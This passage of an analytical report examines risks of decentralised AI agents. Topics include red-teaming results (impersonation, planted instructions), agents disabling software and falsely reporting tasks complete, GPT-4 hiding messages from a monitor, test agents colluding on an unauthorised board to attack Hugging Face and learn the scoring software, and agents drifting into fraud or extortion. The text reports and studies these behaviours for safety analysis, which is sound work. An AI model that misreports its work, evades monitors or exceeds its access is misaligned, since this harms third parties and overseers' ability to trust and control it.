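| Operator's instructions | The company can add rules that its customers can't remove | Whoever launches the agent writes all of them |
| User's requests | The company can refuse some of them | Only the model's training or the launcher's instructions stand in the way |
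| Monitoring | The company can review every step | None, unless the launcher installs it |

Of the four, only training comes with a downloaded model, and its effects are not permanent. Someone who wants the model to write fraudulent offers can train it further on examples of complying with such requests. This further training costs far less than the original training and can undo much of the model's tendency to refuse.

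Suppose a developer discovers that a model meant to be honest sometimes invents hotel confirmations when a sale depends on one. If the developer hosts the model, it can replace the model for every customer at once. If the weights are public, the developer can only publish a corrected version and urge people to use it, and an operator who profits from the invented confirmations has a reason to keep the old one.

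Sealing the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE) would prevent the machine's owner from removing its ethical training. But if nobody kept an update key, nobody could correct flaws in that training either.

Sealing the weights doesn't stop the agent's behaviour from changing either. In OpenClaw, the personality and operating instructions are text files that the software adds to the model's input on every turn. Shapira and colleagues note that the agent can edit these files, so its instructions can change during a conversation. An agent could therefore run the exact model its developer tested and still follow rules that nobody approved.

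### An obedient agent can still treat others badly

Whether an agent is ethical involves three separate questions: whose values it should follow, whether it follows them, and whether many agents together produce an acceptable result. Progress on one does not necessarily help answer the others.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of the problem of whose values an agent should follow. An assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user could choose one later and cancel the rest. It would be doing what its user wanted, but it would harm the restaurants and the people who couldn't get a table. Training it to serve its user more faithfully would make the problem worse.

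A company that hosts the assistant could limit each user to two reservations a night. It might do this only to keep restaurants from blocking its agents, but the rule would still protect other people. Someone who runs the assistant at home has less reason to accept such a limit. The LOKA paper proposes letting agents vote on ethical questions, but a vote would help only if the assistant's owner had to respect the result.

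### Agents of Chaos

Researchers can more easily test whether agents follow the right person's instructions. In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic hosts. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and long-term memory. They could run commands on their machines and change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions.

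For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. They impersonated owners, applied social pressure and planted instructions in material the agents would read. The paper describes 11 cases in which something went wrong. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and got stuck in loops that used up resources. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another.

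In one case, an agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed they had not.

The paper also describes attacks that failed. For example, one agent refused to help forge the sender of an email, and another resisted an attempt to manipulate it.

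The study was designed to find out what can go wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The agents were also less autonomous than their setup suggests. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs doing, but the agents rarely used these checks to pursue a goal on their own. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. This may be partly because the scheduling software often failed.

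The false reports of success matter most for decentralised agents. The researchers could inspect the machines and see that a report was wrong, but if an agent runs in a TEE that nobody can inspect, its report may be all its principal receives.

In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects to letting one agent plan a task, carry it out and judge the result. Ruan proposes giving these jobs to separate parties, with an independent check before any irreversible step. This would be sensible for a hotel voucher, because the checker could ask the hotel whether the voucher was valid. Without its own access to the facts, a checker would have to rely on the agent's report, even if it was false. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it promotes a blockchain belonging to the foundation Ruan works for.

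### Good agents, bad results

Even if every agent followed suitable values, the results could be bad. Hammond and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens:

- **Miscoordination:** agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and end up with a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any other.
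- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where they are supposed to compete or act separately.

To test for miscoordination, they had language models decide how a car should make way for an ambulance. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American practice of moving to the right and another on the Indian practice of moving to the left. A model that could interpret images described each traffic scene to both copies, which then chose what to do.

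The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%). Copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training failed in only two of 40 (5%). Each specialised model followed the rule it had learned. Either rule would have worked if both cars had followed it, so testing the cars separately would have found nothing wrong.

The experiment deliberately combined two conventions that would seldom meet on a real road, but agents on the internet cross borders far more easily than cars do. A hotel's agent might treat silence as acceptance of an offer while a traveller's agent treats it as refusal. Independent operators have to agree on a convention because no central service can impose one on all their agents.

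As an example of conflict, Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of agents share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all do. The most successful of the 15 language models tested kept the resource going in only 54% of runs. Teaching all the agents the same convention wouldn't be enough here, because each could still gain by breaking it.

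The example of collusion comes from German petrol stations, many of which began to use price-setting software in 2017. The software adjusted prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Its adoption raised margins by 28% in areas with two competing stations, and by 9% across all areas with some competition. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the programs learned to keep prices high together. The evidence is indirect because it comes from prices rather than a recorded agreement, and software that learns from its competitors' reactions may be able to keep prices high without one.

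A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. Letting agents talk to each other could help the two cars agree which way to move, but it could also help two petrol stations' agents agree on a price. Reading the agents' messages might not expose the agreement. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 hid a message in ordinary-looking text and got it past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5.

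*Trustworthy Agent Network* (Yao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that methods for aligning single agents can't deal with failures that arise between agents, and that designers have to build trust into a network from the beginning. It is a vision paper and offers a framework rather than a tested system. The driving experiment supports the first conclusion, but the second is hard to apply to agents already in use, whose owners never agreed to join a common network.

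### How a group becomes biased when its members are not

Agents can also develop conventions that nobody gave them. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. In a typical run, there were 24 agents, all using the same language model, and ten letters of the alphabet to choose from. The game worked as follows:

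1. The software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter.
2. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.
3. Each agent received a record of its last five games, including its partner's choices.
4. The software picked another pair, and so on.

The agents were not told they belonged to a group, and the group received no reward for agreeing. Yet the agents settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds with three of them. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

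Some letters won much more often than others, although each should win about equally often if the agents have no preferences. Sometimes the individual agents preferred a letter from the start, but the group could favour one even when the individual agents had no preference.

The researchers traced this in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. In their first game, agents using Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. In the second game, the figure was 48.7%. By the third, it was 56.3%, because the agents did not react to the two letters in the same way:

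| The agent's first two games | Chance of returning to the first letter |
|---|---|
| Tried M, then Q, and failed to match both times | 84.8% |
| Tried Q, then M, and failed to match both times | 45.1% |

An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same chance in both rows. This difference appears only once an agent has a history, so a test of new agents would miss it. Once slightly more agents chose M, others were more likely to succeed with M and stick to it, so M's lead grew.

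Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the losing letter, to see how many it would take to change an established convention. The share needed depended on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. It ranged from 2%, or about one agent in the group of 48 used for that model, to 67%. Some groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure.

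A choice between Q and M has no moral content, and the researchers leave tests of more sensitive norms to later work. The agents in each group used the same model and met at random, unlike agents on a real network, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, the experiment shows that a safety test of one new agent can miss a tendency that appears only after many agents interact. The result about minorities also makes Sybil attacks more worrying, because someone who can register identities for less than a dollar each may be able to change a group's behavior with only a few stubborn agents.

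### What people made of Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, seemed to show agents forming a society by themselves. Within days, agents there had discussed their consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans and declared humanity obsolete. This would be an alarming sign of what agents do together if they had done it without human prompting.

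Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how often they did. OpenClaw agents normally wake up to check the forum at regular intervals of four hours or more, but a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li measured how irregular each agent's posting was by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts, $\sigma$, by the average gap, $\mu$:

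$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours average 4 hours and give a value of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

The data covered 14 days and 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six phenomena that spread widely outside the forum, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments.

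These percentages are shares of authors rather than posts, so they don't measure how much of the forum's content people steered. They also leave out more than 80% of the agents. An agent may post irregularly because its computer is unreliable or because it finds little to respond to. Li found no significant link between timing and two independent indicators, the content of the posts and the characteristics of the owners' accounts.

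Li's main evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a person to reconnect it. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the theory that people were closely involved with those agents. But it may show only that their owners were paying attention, since an owner can quickly reconnect an agent and then leave it alone.

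An agent that posts on a regular schedule may still be expressing views that a person gave it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Some owners give detailed directions, while others leave the agent a lot of freedom. If an agent posts a hostile manifesto every four hours, the hostility could come from a person who wrote "you despise humanity" in its settings file.

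Researchers have made different assumptions about who was on the forum. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a society whose interactions involve no human users. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days and almost 2.4 million posts, says there is no way to tell whether a given agent is autonomous or operated by a person. The second view is more convincing. Li cites reports that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

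The conversations were also less social than the screenshots suggested. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents almost never reciprocated each other's interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found similarly shallow conversations in the first three and a half days.

Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents develop hostile values together, but better evidence of how easily people can hide behind agents. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got past the forum's checks to run large spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents. Another study cited by Li found such instructions in 2.6% of the content.

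### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence of agents acting together, because OpenAI, which ran the agents, had records of what they did. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking abilities and meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another. Instead, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

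METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring software worked, and less at stealing the answers. So the agents apparently broke into another company's systems for a purpose connected with their assigned test. An agent with an ordinary goal can still do harm if it disregards other people's property.

This is closest to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, since the agents cooperated when they were supposed to work separately. The agents averaged nearly 60 messages or files each. They clearly could influence one another, and they shared access information. But the totals don't show how many of the 700 would have joined without the board, or why the other 500 or so did not. To measure that influence, someone would have to repeat the test with and without a way for the agents to communicate.

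One company ran all the agents, so the incident shows that central control doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour, not that decentralisation causes it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers.

Central control made the response easier. OpenAI could examine all 70,000 messages together and shut down every agent. If 700 people had each been running one of the attackers, each person would have had only a small part of the record and could have stopped only one agent. The developer of their shared model could have retrained it but couldn't have made the owners install the new version.

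### Does the need to earn select for bad conduct?

An agent that funds itself is also under pressure to earn money, because it stops running if it can't cover its costs. Qu and colleagues argue that as such an agent adjusts its methods to earn more, it may discover that illegal or dubious work pays better. It could drift into spam or phishing even if its developer gave it a harmless purpose. Unlike ordinary malware, it could also keep improving its methods by tracking which ones bring in money. It wouldn't be confined to online crime either, since platforms such as RentaHuman already let agents hire people for physical tasks.

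In Hyperdimensional, Ball adds extortion to the list. An agent can read enormous amounts of text cheaply, so it could search public data for signs of an affair and demand money to keep quiet.

Selection can have the same effect even if no agent ever changes its behaviour. Suppose there are 990 honest agents and 10 dishonest ones. Each month, 5% of the honest agents run out of money, while the dishonest ones earn enough to increase their number by 20%. After 20 months, the expected numbers are:

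$$990 \times 0.95^{20} \approx 355 \qquad 10 \times 1.20^{20} \approx 383$$

The dishonest agents are now the majority, although none of the honest ones became dishonest. If blacklisting agents and freezing their funds had instead shrunk the dishonest group by 10% a month, only about one dishonest agent would be left.

Selection can also work against careful agents. Ruan argues that safety-conscious agents are at a disadvantage because precautions take time and money. The self-supporting agent in the earlier example had a margin of $32 a week. If confirming bookings with hotels cost it $5 a day, or $35 a week, the checks would exceed that margin. A competitor that skipped them could survive without committing any crime, at least until its customers noticed the difference.

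The evidence for this comes from simulations. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents repeatedly played a game that tempted them to be selfish, and each new generation could inherit the strategies that had worked best. Groups using Claude cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. Groups using GPT-4 started at about 70% and declined, while those using Gemini often fell below 60%. Selection didn't push every model in the same direction, which suggests that the developer's training still matters under competition. However, the models are now old, and nobody had tampered with their training.

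Ruan cites a more worrying simulation, La Serenissima, in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises and accumulated wealth much faster than the honest ones. But the figure is second-hand, comes from one artificial economy, and appears in a paper that promotes a remedy. Selection among Spore.fun's agents involved real money, but it rewarded whatever raised the price of a coin. Nobody has yet compared honest and dishonest self-supporting agents in a real market.

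Ball's proposal to blacklist criminal agents but let lawful ones work is meant to make honesty pay better than crime. Let $g$ be an agent's weekly profit from fraud, $\ell$ its weekly profit from lawful work, $q$ the chance of being caught in a given week, and $L$ what it loses if that happens. Fraud pays better if:

$$g - qL > \ell$$

Suppose fraud brings in $400 a week and the chance of being caught is 10%. If an agent makes $32 a week from lawful work, being caught would have to cost it more than $3,680 for honesty to pay better. Excluding it from lawful work for a year wouldn't be enough, because it would lose only $1,664 in profit. If lawful work paid $200 a week, being caught would have to cost more than $2,000, and a year's exclusion would be a serious deterrent because the agent would lose $10,400.

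Ball expects competition to leave lawful agents barely covering their costs. If it does, they would have little to lose, which is a problem for his proposal. Freezing an agent's funds adds to the loss only if it has savings that someone can freeze. The loss is also smaller if the agent can return under a new name, which is why Ball wants each agent to have an identifier as permanent as an American's Social Security number.

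Reputation has a similar problem. Customers might pay more for an agent that confirms its bookings, which would cover the $35, but only if they can tell which agents do this. The ratings on today's open registries don't show it reliably.

Training can help where deterrence is weak, because a model trained to respect legal and ethical limits may refuse to commit some crimes, however profitable. But Qu and colleagues warn that economic pressure can continue for as long as the agent runs. Training also gives no protection if the deployer removes it before launch.

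Ball considers a penalty that would apply to a whole model. If enough agents based on that model committed crimes, every self-sovereign agent using it could lose access to the lawful economy. This would give AI companies, and the AI systems that increasingly do their research, a reason to make future models behave well. But it would also punish honest agents for crimes committed by others running the same weights, and a competitor could run a few criminal copies to get a rival's model blacklisted.

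## Could agents settle ethical questions by voting among themselves?

Training and penalties are meant to make individual agents behave well. The LOKA paper by Ranjan and colleagues proposes that agents should also check one another, by voting on whether a proposed action is ethical. It calls this the Decentralized Ethical Consensus Protocol. The agents would decide without a central authority, and a blockchain could keep a permanent record of each decision.

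### How the vote works

The paper's own example is a proposal to share patient data in the European Union. The procedure would run as follows:

1. Each agent has an ethics profile, which lists its field, its jurisdiction and a set of principles with weights. The agent in the example works in healthcare, and gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and utility (the benefit of sharing) a weight of 0.6.
2. Each agent consults its profile, votes to approve or deny the action, and gives a reason.
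3. The software multiplies the agent's reputation by an urgency factor. The result is how much its vote counts.
4. The software adds up the votes on each side, and the larger total wins.
5. If no option has more than half of the total, the decision goes to a person, to a "jurisdictional override" or to a rotating committee of agents with high reputations.

The agent in the example votes to deny, on the grounds that privacy outweighs utility under the EU's data protection law. Its reputation is 0.85 and the urgency is 0.4, so its vote counts for 0.34.

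Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the profiles could come from human ethicists, from regulators, or from the agents themselves through further training. Whoever writes the profiles settles much of the moral question before any agent votes.

### Five false agents outvote three real ones

Suppose three established agents, each with a reputation of 0.9 and an urgency of 0.5, vote to deny the request. Someone who wants the data then mounts a Sybil attack, creating five false identities that vote to approve it. Their reputation is only 0.3, but their urgency is 1.0:

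$$\text{deny: } 3 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1.35 \qquad \text{approve: } 5 \times 0.3 \times 1.0 = 1.50$$

Approval wins with about 53% of the total. Since that is more than half, the fallback doesn't apply and no person reviews the case.

The urgency factor makes the attack easier. The paper describes urgency as a feature of the task, but its sample code stores a separate value for each agent, which an attacker might be able to choose. Giving every voter the same urgency would prevent this, but the factor would then have no effect, because multiplying both totals by the same number can't change which is larger. The attacker would also still win with ten false identities instead of five, which would cost $8.80 to register at AgentDID's estimated price of $0.88 each.

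New agents could start with a reputation of zero, so that their votes had no weight. This would delay the attacker until the false agents had built up some reputation, but it would leave honest newcomers with no influence on the result.

### What the sample code would do

The paper includes a short program to illustrate the vote. The function that decides an agent's vote receives the proposed action but never uses it. It approves the action if the first principle in the agent's profile has a weight above 0.5, and otherwise denies it. The healthcare agent's first principle is privacy, with a weight of 0.9, so the code would approve sharing the patient data, although the paper records a denial, and would log privacy as the principle behind the approval. It would also approve any other action, including publishing the data online. Listing utility first wouldn't change these votes, because its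 weight of 0.6 is also above 0.5.

The code also doesn't check whether the winner has more than half of the total. With two options, this matters only in an exact tie, when the code picks whichever option received the first vote. The fallback would be needed more often if agents could choose a third option, such as sharing the data without names, because the winner could then have less than half.

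In a second sample, a committee of up to five trusted agents chooses the most common proposal. Each proposal includes the name of the agent that made it, so no two proposals match and the choice is arbitrary.

These are faults in an illustrative sketch, and a programmer could fix most of them quickly. It would be harder to make an agent apply a principle such as privacy to an action that the people who wrote its profile never considered. A working version would probably use a language model for this, so the result would depend on the quality of the models' judgments.

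### When a majority does better than one voter

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the original version assumes that voters choose between two options, that they are all equally likely to be right, that each is right more often than wrong, and that they don't influence one another or share an outside influence. Under these conditions, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. If eleven voters are each right 70% of the time, the chance that at least six are right is:

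$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.7^{k} \times 0.3^{11-k} \approx 0.92$$

If eleven independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if the voters are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, because the other ten votes add no information. And if independent voters are each right only 30% of the time, a majority of eleven is right about 8% of the time, which is much worse than relying on a single voter.

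The size of the majority also matters. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. LOKA's rule would carry out an 8–6 decision in the same way as a unanimous one. A unanimous panel can also be wrong, and the user can't tell from the vote when it is.

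### Models that make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies should make their votes more independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much this helps. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94%.

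A formula from survey statistics converts the nine models into an equivalent number of independent voters. With $k$ models and an average correlation of $\phi$ between their errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the number is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

At the same correlation, even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous answers were more accurate than average, but 9.1% of them were still wrong.

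Waiting for better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. People share mistakes too, but apparently less often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

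A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were right were often outvoted. In a vote on an ethical question, one agent that noticed a serious problem could likewise lose to fourteen that missed it.

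Voting works better if the voters have different information. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to identify members of the public speaking at city council meetings. All three ran on the same model, but each received different examples or a different amount of the surrounding conversation. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. By the same logic, a hospital might gain more from one agent that reads the patients' consent forms and another that checks the researchers' security than from ten agents that read the same summary.

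### When models discuss moral questions

All these tests had answers that someone could mark as right or wrong. For moral questions, researchers can at least test whether a group of models reaches different conclusions than its members do individually.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on standard dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model first rated the acceptability of the action on its own, on a scale from 1 to 7. Copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma in groups of two or three for six rounds. For all six models, the groups rated direct harm for the greater good as more acceptable than the single model did, although for GPT-4.1 the difference was significant only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save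 several, did not change significantly.

Human groups shift in the same direction, and philosophers disagree about whether the shift is a mistake. As in the naming game, testing each agent alone would not have revealed the shift. LOKA's basic vote involves no discussion, so it might avoid this effect, but its committees could be affected if their members deliberate.

The rules of a discussion also affect the verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in the 1,000 disputes that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one format, two models answered at the same time, read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Gemini changed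 its first verdict in about 41%. The two models initially disagreed but later reached agreement in 290 debates, so they must have settled on GPT-4.1's original verdict in at least 284 of them.

In the other format, the models answered in turn, and GPT-4.1 became much more likely to agree with verdicts already given. A stubborn model could therefore dominate in one format and follow the first speaker in another. Newer models may behave differently, but anyone designing a vote among agents would still have to check whether the speaking order determined the outcome.

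### Agreement, correctness and consent

If eleven agents vote unanimously to share patients' data, their vote doesn't show that sharing it is right or that the patients have any reason to accept the decision.

Sasahara and colleagues limit their analysis to questions that have a correct answer. Some parts of an ethical decision are factual, such as whether the patients signed a consent form or whether an outsider could identify them from the data, and a vote might help with those. But there is no agreed way to check whether privacy matters more than the chance of a new treatment. Even if that question has a correct answer, nobody can measure whether the agents find it 70% of the time or 30%, so nobody knows whether voting makes them more or less reliable.

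Comparing the agents with people is a partial substitute. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected moral judgements on 500 short scenarios from three leading models and a pool of five human annotators. The models gave the same verdict as most of the annotators in 88–89% of cases. Their reasons matched much less well. When people and models judged an action wrong, they chose the principles it violated from a list of ten, and Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical):

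| Whose reasons | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two leading models | 0.69 |
| Two people | 0.42 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 |

The leading models gave more uniform reasons than people did. Models that reach the usual verdict for unusual reasons may disagree with people in a new kind of case, and they may all do so at once. The evidence is limited because there were few annotators and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. Machidon and colleagues use the human majority as a point of comparison and say explicitly that it is not the moral truth.

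The models' values may also be unrepresentative. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a sample of US adults and found that most models gave more weight to values associated with liberals and less to those associated with conservatives. The more advanced models differed more from the sample. Even an honest vote among such agents would underrepresent some people's values.

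People may accept a decision even if it is wrong. They often accept losing an election, for example, because they had a vote and can try to reverse the result at the next one. The patients in LOKA's example have no vote, and the agents will not suffer if the patients' data leaks. A vote among agents also favours whoever can afford to run the most of them. An insurer running 500 agents that all do real work can outvote a patient running one, without creating any false identities. The vote also would not make sharing the data lawful, because a hospital in the EU needs a legal basis for it and the approval of other agents is not one.

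Ruan, whose own scheme relies on votes in a DAO, acknowledges that more theoretical work is needed on when everyone taking part would accept the result of such votes. Explaining why the results should bind people who took no part is even harder.

### The case for letting agents vote

Many agents outside central services have no ethical check beyond their own training and instructions, so a vote could still be an improvement.

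One advantage of voting is that the reasons are visible. LOKA's log would show which agents approved an action and which principle each one cited, so a patient could object that an agent had overstated the benefit of sharing. A company that makes such decisions internally may publish nothing. However, the LOKA paper also proposes encrypting the votes to keep agents' ethical preferences private. The software would add up the encrypted votes, and a group of key holders would decrypt only the total. That could protect agents' owners from retaliation, but it would hide the reasons unless the designers revealed them some other way.

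A vote could also respect local norms, because each profile names a jurisdiction. An agent in the EU could take a stricter view of privacy than one elsewhere, though a global company may prefer a single rule for everybody. But all votes are counted together, so three European agents that refuse to share European patients' data could lose to five agents from a country where sharing is normal, unless the jurisdictional override protects the local rule. Naming a jurisdiction also doesn't guarantee that the model understands its norms. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral verdicts changed with the language of the question but did not consistently follow the values of that language's speakers.

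The most persuasive advantage of voting is that no single company decides. If a hospital, a patients' group and a regulator each run a voting agent, none of them can quietly change the rules to suit itself. This works best if the three have different interests and use different models, because if they all use one developer's model, that developer's training influences every vote.

Votes may be more useful for finding cases that a person should decide than for settling them. A rule that sends an action to a person whenever an established agent objects would have defeated the attack with five false identities, because three established agents had voted to deny. But the rule would let one overcautious agent hold up harmless decisions, and it wouldn't catch mistakes that all the agents share.

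### ETHOS: people make the rules

Chaffer and colleagues also want decentralised decisions, but in their framework, ETHOS (Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System), people do the voting. Developers, regulators, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users would take part through a DAO.

| | LOKA | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Agents | People and organisations |
| What they vote on | Individual actions | Ethical guidelines, risk thresholds and the approval of high-risk agents |
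| What makes a vote count for more | Reputation and urgency | Relevant expertise and reputation |
| Where people come in | They may write the profiles, oversee critical decisions or settle a deadlock | They make the rules, and smart contracts enforce them |

People can vote on general rules, but not on every action that thousands of agents take. ETHOS is slower to respond to an unusual case, and a rule may not fit it. But the people affected could have a vote, which gives them a better reason to accept the result.

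Disputes would arise over how the rules apply. Chaffer and colleagues imagine an agent that distributes humanitarian aid mainly to large cities, because they are cheaper to reach, and neglects small communities. The independent verifiers they suggest for compensation claims would also check this agent's records, and a smart contract could then impose a fine or change how the agent operates.

Somebody has to judge how much extra it is fair to spend on reaching a remote village before the contract can enforce that judgement, because the records could show only how much food each village received. Automatic enforcement can also make a wrong judgement more harmful. A fund can refund a fine, but if the contract diverts food from a city that turns out to need it, the people there may go hungry before anyone corrects the error.

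ETHOS would make the people who check incoming data put down a deposit, which they would lose for approving false information. That incentive is sensible for questions such as whether a truck arrived, but it would work badly for questions of fairness, where nobody can prove an answer false. If checkers lost money for disagreeing with the majority, they would have a reason to guess what others would say instead of giving their own view.

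Giving experts' votes more weight has a similar limit. A doctor may know better than most people whether a diagnostic agent is accurate, but expertise in logistics doesn't give anyone a special claim to decide how much a remote village's hunger should count. Somebody also has to decide who qualifies as an expert, and the villagers who received no food may never have heard of the DAO.

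## Who should issue identities and set the rules?

Blacklists, bonds, insurance and votes among agents all work better if a cheat can't come back under a new name. To prevent that, somebody has to vouch for which agent is which. But an issuer that can refuse or withdraw an identity can shut an agent out of every service that asks for one. This gives the issuer some of the central power that decentralised deployment was supposed to remove.

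The *root of trust* in an identity system is the party or key that everyone else accepts without further proof. When a hotel checks an agent's credential, it may find that a second organisation vouches for the issuer and a third vouches for the second. The chain must eventually reach a name on the hotel's own list of trusted issuers, and the hotel cannot use cryptography to decide who belongs on that list.

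### Four places to put the root of trust

| | Who controls the root of trust | Who can be shut out | What happens to an agent that doesn't join |
|---|---|---|---|
| State registry | The government and the registrars it authorises | People it can't or won't verify, and agents with no legal owner | It loses services that require registration, or becomes illegal if registration is compulsory |
| Large platform | The company | Customers the company bans or doesn't serve | It can't use that company's services, and others may not recognise it |
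| Open standard | Each service, which chooses the issuers it accepts | Anyone whose issuer few services accept | Services may treat it as an anonymous visitor |
| Blockchain registry | The registry's code and, in practice, the bodies that certify agents | Few people at registration, but anyone the certifiers refuse | It can trade with whoever will accept an uncertified agent |

A large platform can start issuing identities quickly because it already knows its customers. According to Google Cloud's Chinese-language setup guide, *使用 Agent CLI 和代理身份创建和部署代理*, each agent deployed with the platform's identity feature receives an identity in the SPIFFE format, an open standard for naming software. Anyone can use the format, but Google issues these identities, so a customer who loses Google's hosting presumably loses them too.

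Companies also differ in whom they trust. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that verify customers before giving them advanced hacking capabilities. Each company decides for itself who qualifies and when to suspend access.

An open standard lets many issuers work side by side. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) presents a network in which users control their own agent identities through DIDs, and different internet domains can connect to one another. No single company has to approve everyone. But a hotel has to decide which issuers to trust, and if most hotels copy the same short list, whoever writes it has a lot of power.

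The certificates behind secure websites follow open standards, and many organisations can issue them, but a few makers of browsers and operating systems decide which issuers their software accepts. If they drop an issuer, websites using its certificates stay online, but most visitors see a warning instead of the page.

Blockchain registries such as ERC-8004 let almost anyone register, so people can learn little about an agent from its entry. ETHOS, the framework by Chaffer and colleagues, would add certificates called *soulbound tokens*, which the holder can't transfer. An agent would receive one after passing, for example, a privacy audit, and a smart contract could revoke it after a breach.

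Soulbound tokens would stop an owner from selling a certificate separately, but not from selling the private key to the wallet that contains it. Certifying bodies would issue the certificates, and somebody has to choose those bodies. A blockchain can make their decisions public and hard to alter, but it can't make the bodies fair or competent. An agent that they refused to certify would have a permanent identity that few customers trusted.

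### China's plans for registering agents

China has gone a long way towards a state registry, but not all of its announcements have the same force.

| Arrangement | Who is behind it | Status |
|---|---|---|
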